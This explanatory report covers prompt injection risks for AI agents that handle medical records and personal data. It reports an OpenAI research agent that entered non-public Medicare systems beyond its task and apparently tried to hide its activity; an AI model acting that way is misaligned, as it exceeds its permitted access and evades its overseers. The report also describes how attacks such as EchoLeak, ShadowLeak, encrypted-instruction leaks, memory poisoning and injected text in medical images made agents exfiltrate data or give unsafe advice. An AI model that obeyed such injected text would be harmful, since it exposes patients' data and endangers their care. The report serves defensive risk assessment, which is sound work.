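# Prompt injection risks for AI agents with access to medical records and other sensitive personal data

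## Prompt injection and agents that read personal records

Prompt injection is text placed in a large language model's input that makes the model act against the intentions of the people who run or use it. It matters most for AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and carry them out by calling tools, such as a record search or an email service. An injection can make an agent send a file or change a booking, rather than just give a bad answer as a plain chatbot would.

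Such agents appeal to health care providers because so much of their work is reading and answering text. Armitage (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of an agent in British general practice that has access to a patient's record, processes incoming letters, arranges tests and books consultations. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Almost everything in a patient's chart is sensitive, so a clinic that connects an agent to its records is departing from that advice and needs its own reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

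### A clinic's agent

A clinic might use an agent to handle its inbox. The agent reads incoming patient messages and referral letters, looks up the patient's chart in the clinic's digital record system (the electronic health record, or EHR), then drafts and sends a reply.

Most of this exists already. At BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine, a tool from the EHR company Epic reads a patient's message and relevant parts of the record, then drafts a response. According to WashU IT, a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft before anything is sent. The agent in the example skips that review. No source describes a hospital using such an agent for its inbox, but suppliers are moving towards more autonomy. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) describes Agent Factory, a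 platform on which health systems build agents that act across workflows. Early adopters use it now, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027. Diaz reported in October, in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (2026), that the company was also looking at agents for routine visits.

There is little evidence on how medical agents behave in live care. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments, and that they evaluated safety less consistently than task performance.

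The example agent reads text from outsiders, has access to sensitive data and can send messages outside the clinic. The Rule of Two, a design rule for agents, forbids combining all three without human supervision.

### One stream of text

An agent's model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a chart or sending a message. Suppose a patient writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. The harness assembles an input from the clinic's standing instructions, the task and her message. The model continues that text with a request to search the chart. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and passes the whole text back. The model then requests the cardiologist's letter, and the harness adds that too. After a few such rounds, the model outputs a reply and a command to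 send it, and the harness carries out the command.

The model receives the clinic's instructions, the patient's question, years of notes and a letter from another hospital as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Developers label the parts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels carry a ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's message and the model should treat material from tools as information rather than as commands. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned, more or less well, to give them weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

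Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its label. They trained simple classifiers to detect a passage's label from a model's internal activations, using identical web text under every label so that only the label differed. When they ran the classifiers on conversations, text written in the style of a user registered mostly as user text, even where it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

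Separating instructions from data is even harder in medicine because genuine referral letters are full of instructions. A cardiologist may ask the clinic to repeat a blood test, stop one drug and start another. An agent that treated every letter only as data would be of little use, so the clinic wants it to act on some outside requests and ignore others, depending on who is asking and what they ask for.

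Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that better training cannot completely close the gap for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same machinery. Their modest requirement is that a decision such as whether to call a tool may depend on what an outsider's text means, but not on irrelevant details of how the outsider encoded that meaning.

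Their proof begins with a detection problem: given only the model's internal representation of a passage, how reliably could anyone tell whether the passage came from a trusted source? If both sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector still mislabels one passage in twenty. At the model's input some overlap is certain, since the word "should" becomes the same list of numbers whether the clinic or a stranger wrote it. Two further steps complete the argument. Outsiders' text feeds into the same calculation that produces the decision about tools, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

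Deeper inside the network, context changes those numbers and could in principle separate trusted from untrusted text. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the two still overlap there. This is the weakest part of the proof, though measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption is realistic. The theorem also does not estimate how often attacks succeed. It shows only that security cannot be guaranteed when the model itself makes the security decision. It does not apply to decisions made by a separate program, such as whether a message may leave the clinic.

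### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Most software queries databases in a language called SQL, and websites used to build their queries by pasting a visitor's typed text into a command. A visitor who typed the right characters into a name field could therefore give the database commands. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a passage and instead followed a command inside it. Willison (2022) recognized the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text and proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

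Willison also hoped that prompt injection could be fixed the way SQL injection is. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command. Willison wanted a model that would accept instructions and data separately too. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of current models.

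In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C called comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine processes commands and stored values separately, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in the CV that the model treats as an instruction to approve it. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

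David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks nobody can fully fix a language model in this respect. The people responsible therefore have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. If they cannot, he suggests, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He estimates the impact by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the clinic, that means imagining that anyone who writes a referral letter can use its chart search and outgoing mail.

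OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the problem with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving something away. The comparison mostly holds, because phishing also has no complete technical fix and organisations manage it with several partial ones. But it slightly overstates the agent's defences. A receptionist who doubts a letter can telephone the hospital that supposedly sent it, while an agent has only the checks that someone built into it. OpenAI also warns that a broad instruction to review a mailbox and do whatever is needed makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. The clinic's agent works under a similarly broad instruction all day.

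### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected instructions. For example, a patient chatting with a clinic's booking assistant might try to make it disregard the clinic's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a referral letter or a web page. The attacker needs no account and no contact with the agent, and the person who set the agent to work may have done nothing unusual. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an example in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. A stranger emails someone whose agent manages their mail, and text concealed in the email makes the agent gather confidential correspondence and send it to the attacker.

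Until early 2023, when companies were first connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that a model that retrieves documents also takes in any instructions other people have put in them. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, but attacks through retrieved documents are still the most important kind for an agent that reads a clinic's mail.

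When a patient uses an assistant built for patients, a prompt injection in the patient's message is direct because the patient is the user. The injection is indirect if clinic staff run an agent over their inbox, since the patient is then an outsider. Designers of the clinic's agent should therefore treat every patient message as untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written or altered. This label describes what the clinic can verify about the text and is not a judgement of the patients, nearly all of whom are honest.

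Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with somebody else's text. Usage still varies, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections when the user's text imitates a more privileged source. Buyers still have good reason to distinguish the two. Clinics routinely send charts to other doctors, so there is no particular reason to expect a model trained to refuse dangerous requests to refuse that one. A supplier's figures on jailbreaks are therefore little guide to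 how its agent will handle a letter containing injected instructions.

### What sets medical records apart

Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace within days, a leaked diagnosis stays with the patient. The leak may also affect relatives if the record covers inherited disease. Armitage notes that a general practice holds medical histories, mental health data, prescriptions and safeguarding information (about protecting children and vulnerable adults) on thousands of people. He warns that one successful attack could expose a practice's entire database, which is true if the agent has access to all of it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that the same injection does limited damage when an agent is tightly confined and far more when it has broad permissions.

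Records also consist largely of prose. An attacker can put any sentence in a letter but can put little in a field that holds only a number, such as a potassium result.

Much of that prose comes from outside, in referrals, uploaded documents and messages, and the volume is growing. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reported on a *JAMA* study that found a 153% rise in patient-written messages between 2020 and 2025. Clinicians at BJC and WashU receive more than 5 million a year. Organisations that use Epic exchanged 9 billion records last year, according to Fierce Healthcare, and more than 300 health systems now use Epic's AI summaries of patients' charts, which can include notes from other providers. In Epic's own survey, 68% of users said that summaries with outside notes had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. A clinic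 could avoid a good deal of risk by keeping outside documents away from the agent, but this would make the agent much less useful.

When staff file an outside letter in a patient's chart, its source becomes harder to see, because it sits beside the clinic's own notes and a later search can return both. The chart then contains untrusted text, even though it comes from the clinic's own system. An instruction in a letter that arrived in March could reach the model in November, when the agent looks up the same patient for an unrelated question. Such text can also persist in the memory that some agents keep between tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes how corrupt information in that memory can keep shaping an agent's actions long after the original source is gone.

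### Disclosure, altered care and disruption

Greshake and colleagues' list of threats includes data theft, manipulated content and loss of service, all of which have clear counterparts in a clinic.

The most obvious risk is disclosure, where the agent puts one patient's details into a reply to another or sends a chart to an address that an attacker supplied. Security specialists call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, and researchers have demonstrated it against widely used office assistants. It requires some route out of the clinic, which the example agent has because it sends its own replies.

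Prompt injection can alter an agent's advice or the records themselves without sending any data out, so removing the agent's ability to send messages would not prevent it. Greshake and colleagues found that a model given injected instructions could summarise documents wrongly or leave out sources. They expected users to be most exposed where the information was hard to check, as in a long document. A clinician who asks for a summary because the chart is long is in this position. The patient can be harmed if the summary omits an allergy or the agent writes a false entry into the record.

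Disrupted service can be serious, though it sounds like the mildest of the three. An injection might stop the agent from producing anything useful, or make it run pointless searches while the inbox fills. The harm depends on how much the clinic relies on the agent. If staff no longer read the inbox themselves, a message about chest pain can go unread until somebody notices that the agent has stalled.

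## Leaks of personal data through injected instructions

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly used injected instructions to extract emails, files and chat histories from widely used AI assistants. Almost all published cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked a product under controlled conditions and told the vendor. No publicly confirmed case has turned up of prompt injection exposing real patients' records. An AI agent did leak patients' information at a hospital in Ontario, but the leak did not involve prompt injection.

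The demonstrations still matter to a clinic because these products combine the same three things as its inbox agent, though the data often leaves by a less obvious route.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can read whatever emails and files the employee using it can read. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee one email.

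*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the theft worked. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included a web address that pointed to an outside server and contained confidential details. The employee's software contacted that address automatically while displaying the answer, so the employee did not have to click anything. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list limiting which web addresses the display could load.

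The data leaked even though Copilot could not send emails on its own. A clinic that stops its agent from sending email should therefore also check whether the screen where staff read the agent's answers loads external content.

Aim Security's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the resources Copilot had fetched from Microsoft's services.

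Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the repair was delayed because Microsoft first tried, and failed, to block the attack's routes through each affected app. It had a fix ready by April, but its engineers then found further weaknesses. Adir Gruss, co-founder of Aim Security, said the wait of nearly five months was on the "very high side of something like this". Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, but they also couldn't speed up the repair.

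Aim Security says the flaw affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports only that Microsoft reported no known exploitation. This narrower claim is safer to rely on because a victim would have had little to report. The injected instructions kept Copilot from mentioning the attacker's email in its answer, and a successful theft looked to the employee like a broken image.

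Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. Neither score measures the harm to a particular clinic, which depends on what its assistant can read.

Aim Security also mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. An office that mainly uses Copilot on internal documents loses little by doing this, but the setting is unsuitable for an inbox agent, which has to read external email.

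### ChatGPT and its connected accounts

Users can link ChatGPT to outside services such as Gmail through connectors, which let the assistant read and sometimes change the contents of those accounts. The ShadowLeak attack worked on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail and web browsing. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an address the attacker controlled. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the researchers had a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests.

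In this attack, OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's computers. The Record quotes the researchers as saying, "From the outside, the traffic looks like sanctioned assistant activity." They said the same technique could work through connectors to Google Drive, Dropbox or SharePoint and expose customer records. OpenAI fixed the flaw. A clinic that uses an agent hosted by its supplier cannot rely on its own network monitoring to catch a leak like this, so it needs the supplier's logs of what the agent opened and which addresses it contacted.

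Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported another group of ChatGPT vulnerabilities, called ZombieAgent, in September 2025. They let an attacker extract data from connected services including Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed them in mid-December, and Radware published the details in January 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, 2026).

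SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes AgentForger, a flaw that the security company Zenity found in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. If an employee was logged in and had already connected at least one account, a single click on the attacker's link created a new agent without the employee's knowledge. The agent followed instructions the attacker sent by email, used the employee's connected accounts and emailed back what it found. No new consent screen appeared, because the employee had authorised those accounts earlier for another purpose.

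Zenity reported the AgentForger flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June. The page where users build agents accepted instructions from a web link, so OpenAI could fix the flaw with an ordinary software change. Clinics can reduce their exposure to such flaws by restricting who can create agents and disconnecting accounts no longer in use.

### Grok's chat histories

In August 2026 researchers at the security company Adversa disclosed an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the attack could send the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history to the page's author. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) explains that the page's instructions were encrypted, so the safety checks could not read them. After the page had passed those checks, Grok decrypted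 the instructions with its own code tool. It then opened a web address belonging to the attacker, with the user's data attached, and showed no warning.

According to Cyber Security News (2026), Adversa told xAI about the leak on 3 June, and xAI acknowledged the report without saying when it would act. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August, received no answer, and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. Malwarebytes reported on 25 August that the researchers were holding back full details because xAI had done nothing about the flaw. These reports mention no theft of real users' data.

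About 40% of attempts succeeded, in a small sample of roughly 20. The rest failed because of decryption errors, so they are not evidence that Grok recognised the attack and refused.

The same technique instead made Google's Gemini produce content that it normally refuses to produce, which is closer to jailbreaking than to a leak. Google made improvements but did not fully fix the vulnerability.

A filter that scans incoming letters would have missed these instructions, as the safety checks did. A separate program that decides which addresses an agent may contact would not need to recognise the hostile text. The case also matters for staff who use consumer chatbots. If a nurse pastes a patient's details into one, those details may still be in the chat history when she asks it to summarise a hostile page months later. Malwarebytes advises people not to put sensitive health information into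 AI chats unless they understand how the service handles it.

### The flaws published in July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) collected four pieces of research from July, involving a forged click, a false memory, a rigged model and connectors that change after approval. Only the attack on memory is a clear case of indirect prompt injection, and the four require different precautions.

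Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant operate a user's web browser. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension could start Claude on one of nine preset tasks by faking the user's click. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), the rogue extension must already have permission to run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site, so The Next Web overstates the problem when it writes that any installed extension can do this.

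By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. For users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently, and Manifold raised its severity score from 7.7 to 9.6. Manifold demonstrated the forged trigger but did not show that an attacker could collect what Claude read. It classes the flaw as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker could only choose from prompts that Anthropic had written. The flaw was in the extension, so the choice of model made no difference.

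Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying weakness under an earlier one. The Hacker News unpacked the current version itself, found the fault still there, and reported on 14 July that no patch existed. The researchers had proposed a one-line fix, so organisations can't assume that a supplier will release a simple fix quickly. Until it does, they can keep the approval step switched on and control which extensions staff install.

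In August, Zenity demonstrated a full indirect prompt injection attack on the same product. CTech reported that a malicious email made the browser agent extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts including Slack. The agent acted with the user's identity and permissions throughout. If a doctor's browser is logged in to the record system, an agent in that browser may be able to open every chart the doctor can.

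In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in a personal agent that keeps notes between conversations. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false information, gave the user no sign of having done so, and later acted on it in a new session. Across 56 test cases, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. These rates reflect a well-prepared attacker, because although the attacker had no access to the agent and could not adjust the email after sending it, the team had refined its emails beforehand on a similar system.

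Zhang and colleagues measured corrupted memory rather than stolen data. In a clinic, a false memory might change where the agent sends documents or alter medical advice. The simplest precaution is to use an agent that keeps no memory between patients. If the agent must keep memory, staff need a way to see what it has stored and which document each item came from.

A model can be rigged before a clinic obtains it. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. With ten tainted training examples, about an hour's work and less than £75, they made it write code containing a hidden security hole. David Kaplan of the security firm Origin built a model that secretly stole data through an email tool. Neither attack needs a letter containing injected instructions, so keeping untrusted content away from the agent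 would not help. Some clinics may want to run an open-weight model on their own computers so that records stay in the building, but they still have to ask who trained the model, who has altered it since, and where it can send data.

PromptArmor, another security company, tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 of the descriptions that models use to decide when to call a tool. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools to 24, including its first four that could destroy data. The Zoom connector could send a search to any of ten outside AI suppliers. None of this is an attack, but a connector may work quite differently within months of an organisation approving it. The organisation can ask the vendor to freeze the set of tools, or at least to announce changes before they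 take effect.

In the cases of the forged click and the connectors, the model worked as it should and the failure lay in the system around it. The Next Web concludes that this is true of all four cases, but in the memory attack the model accepted a stranger's text as worth remembering, and the rigged models were themselves the source of the failure.

Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection for AI systems and benefit from alarming descriptions. However, the vendors of the affected products fixed EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and AgentForger, which confirms that those flaws were real.

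### Passwords and other personal data

A demonstration on a commercial product shows that a leak is possible, but usually gives little information about how often an attack would work or which data would leak. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) measured both with a fictitious banking agent in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. The agent worked through 16 customer tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agent security. The material it read contained planted instructions to email the customer's details to an attacker. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent out any of the personal data.

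They tested six models released between 2023 and April 2025, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 (70B) and Llama-4 (17B). The attack success rate was around 20% for most of them and 40% for Llama-4. The attacks also reduced most models' completion rate on the customers' own tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker requested. When the injected text asked only for a password, Llama-4 was the only one of the six models that ever complied. When it asked for personal data without mentioning a password, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama-4. When it asked for both, some models refused to give the password but supplied the account balance and city in the same reply.

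Even passwords sometimes leaked. When the request combined a password with one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in 18.75% of attempts and Llama-4 in 12.5%, while the other four models never did. When the request included two other items, four of the six models leaked the password in at least some attempts.

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the agents' caution about passwords. If so, the same caution may not extend to patient charts, because clinics routinely send charts out, while people should hardly ever email a password. The experiment included no medical records, so it did not test this. A supplier's demonstration that its agent refuses to reveal a password is therefore weak evidence that the agent would protect charts.

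Newer evidence has weakened the finding about passwords as well. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions an attack from the same week in August in which researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox. This single demonstration gives no success rate to compare with the older ones, but it shows that a product in current use can still leak a password, the best-protected item in the 2025 test.

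Alizadeh and colleagues then expanded the test to 48 tasks, using GPT-4o, and found an average attack success rate of about 15%. The rate was higher when the customer's task involved looking up account information or handling authorisation, and lower for payments and transfers. They suggest that an injection works better when it resembles the job the agent is already doing. If so, an inbox agent would be at greater risk, because its job is to look up personal details and put them in messages.

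Two of the defences cut the attack success rate to zero on the original 16 tasks, but none did on the larger set of 48, where one of the two lost most of its effect. A supplier's claim of zero successful attacks therefore means little unless the supplier also says how many tasks it tested and how closely they resemble the clinic's work.

### Criminal use and the lack of a confirmed patient case

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of preparation and does not establish that anyone has stolen medical records this way. Even so, a clinic should no longer assume that only researchers are attempting these attacks.

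In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) wrote in October that, according to experts, an outsider could inject prompts to take over an agent working under a physician's supervision and use it to look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. He gave no example of this happening. The closest result with medical data is from a laboratory test in *MAFIA* (2026), where an agent with a poisoned memory answered a clinician's query about one patient with another patient's prescriptions. The records came from a research database.

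The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. An EchoLeak victim would have seen a broken image, and a ShadowLeak victim's employer might have seen nothing. Hospitals may also not know which agents they have, which would make leaks hard to investigate. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. But only 28% of the organisations had agents in production, so there may be no confirmed case partly because attackers have had few targets.

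### Two incidents without an injection

Unlike the demonstrations, the 2024 Ontario leak exposed real patients' health information. An agent from Otter, a meeting transcription service, joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

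Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented this leak, because nobody had deceived the agent. It had an invitation and did what a meeting assistant is supposed to do. The hospital could have prevented the leak by removing former staff from the invitation, admitting only approved software to clinical meetings, or having a person check the summary and its recipient list before it went out. An inbox agent could make the same mistake by copying its reply to everyone on an old email thread.

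The second incident involved an agent that no health organisation had chosen to use. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network that held information on Medicare, the country's universal health programme. Bettelheim, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, adds that the agent appeared to try to hide its activity. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

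In this case no hostile text led the agent to go beyond its task, so checking the documents it read would not have stopped it. OpenAI could have limited which systems the agent could contact and monitored what it did there. The owner of a records portal cannot control other people's agents and must rely on ordinary security: strong logins, quick fixes for known flaws, and alerts when a visitor tries to access restricted pages.

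## Injected text and medical advice

Besides leaking data, an injection can make an agent recommend the wrong drug, miss a tumour or add a false entry to a patient's chart. A wrong recommendation may be harder for staff to notice than a leak because it reads just like a correct one.

Researchers have caused such errors in many tests. A test's relevance to a clinic's agent depends largely on what the attacker controlled. Someone who can rewrite a user's messages has much more influence over the model than someone who can only send a letter.

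### Simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested three small commercial models in 216 simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. The conversations covered 12 scenarios, from diabetes to nausea in pregnancy. In half of them, a program added hidden text to the patient's third message, which asked for treatment. Some of this text used the patient's details to make an unsuitable remedy sound reasonable. In the most dangerous scenarios, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment.

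Prompt injection succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, while the models gave unsafe recommendations in only 4 of the 108 conversations without injected text. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each failed all 36 of their trials. Claude 3 Haiku failed 30 of 36, but it refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 31 of Gemini's conversations, 30 of GPT-4o-mini's and 14 of Claude's.

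The paper reports success in 33 of 36 trials with extremely high potential harm and 42 of 45 with high potential harm. These counts appear to be swapped, because the paper's table lists five extremely harmful scenarios, and running each three times on three models makes 45 trials. Swapping them back changes little because both rates are above 90%.

The mildest attack, text promoting red ginseng, worked best. It succeeded in all 45 trials, and the advice persisted in 41 of them, whereas advice to take opioids persisted in only half. Lee, Jun and colleagues suggest that remedies with weak supporting evidence do not trigger a model's safety training. Staff would probably also be slower to question a recommendation for a supplement than one for thalidomide in pregnancy.

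In a smaller test in October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. The attack succeeded in all five attempts against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results show that these models could fail, but fifteen attempts at one scenario give only a rough idea of how often.

In both tests, the attacker could alter the patient's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. The sender of a referral letter cannot do this. No clinician checked the advice, and the developers have since released newer models, so the 94% success rate does not predict how often an attack on a clinic's agent would succeed today.

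In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's normal instructions with malicious ones and had it give advice based on real patients' notes. GPT-4o recommended dangerous drug combinations in 61% of cases, up from 1%, and vaccines in 6%, down from 88%. These results are more relevant to attacks by a malicious insider or a compromised supplier than to attacks by an outsider who writes to the clinic.

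The same team also trained models on harmful answers. A version of GPT-4o trained this way scored nearly as well on standard medical questions as one trained on sound answers, so a clinic cannot rule out tampering by checking a model's scores on such questions.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Many models also interpret images, and text inside an image can influence their output. Hospitals routinely receive scans made elsewhere, on discs or through shared servers, so an attacker might not have to break into the hospital's systems to insert such text.

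Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe the images, then repeated the request with injected text meant to make the model overlook the cancer. The text appeared in the written request, in the image or in another image shown just before it. Some versions were tiny or so faint that a person would hardly notice them. Over 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose sharply:

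| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of the abnormalities without any attack, even though the team had chosen highly suspicious ones. None of the models was fit to read scans alone. The injections made their performance much worse, but it is unclear how injections would affect a system good enough for a hospital to buy.

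Faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 58% with bold text and 33% with faint text. As defenses, the team tried adding ethical instructions and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but neither defense helped the other three models.

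Newer models have the same weakness. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate and the most resistant, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the team added misleading text to the request. Misleading text displayed throughout the video reduced it to 50%. Text that appeared only at the start or end had much less effect.

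A false caption made Gemini 2.5 Pro miss bleeding in some clips and report nonexistent bleeding in others. To add such a caption during an operation, an attacker would have to alter the video between the camera and the model, which is much harder than supplying a doctored scan. But misleading text can also get into an image by accident. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) cites a study of tissue slides in which incidental text misled the models.

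### Harmful documents and false statements

Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to the situation of an inbox agent, which mostly reads documents. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) includes 9,697 medical test items, of which 1,226 contain attacks and the rest are ordinary or ambiguous clinical questions. Some attacks place the harmful instructions in the user's question, and others place them in a document supplied with it, such as a false guideline update. A separate model grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, with 3 or more counting as severe.

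The team tested 13 open-weight models. When the attack was in the question, between 64% and 99% of answers were severely harmful, depending on the model. When it was in a document, the range was 2% to 64%. Moderate harm was much more common. Qwen 2.5 32B had the lowest rate of severe harm from documents, at 2%, yet 59% of its answers in that test were at least moderately harmful. A supplier that reports only severe failures could therefore make a weak system look safe.

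Extra medical training did not protect the models. The four with the highest rates of severe harm from documents had all received it.

The percentages are imprecise because each is based on fewer than 70 attacks. They are also probably too high, because the grading model produced unusable output in 27% of its judgements on attacks and the team counted those as harmful. Every document test gave the model the harmful document directly, so MPIB does not measure how often a search would find it. This last limitation matters less for an inbox agent, which reads whatever arrives.

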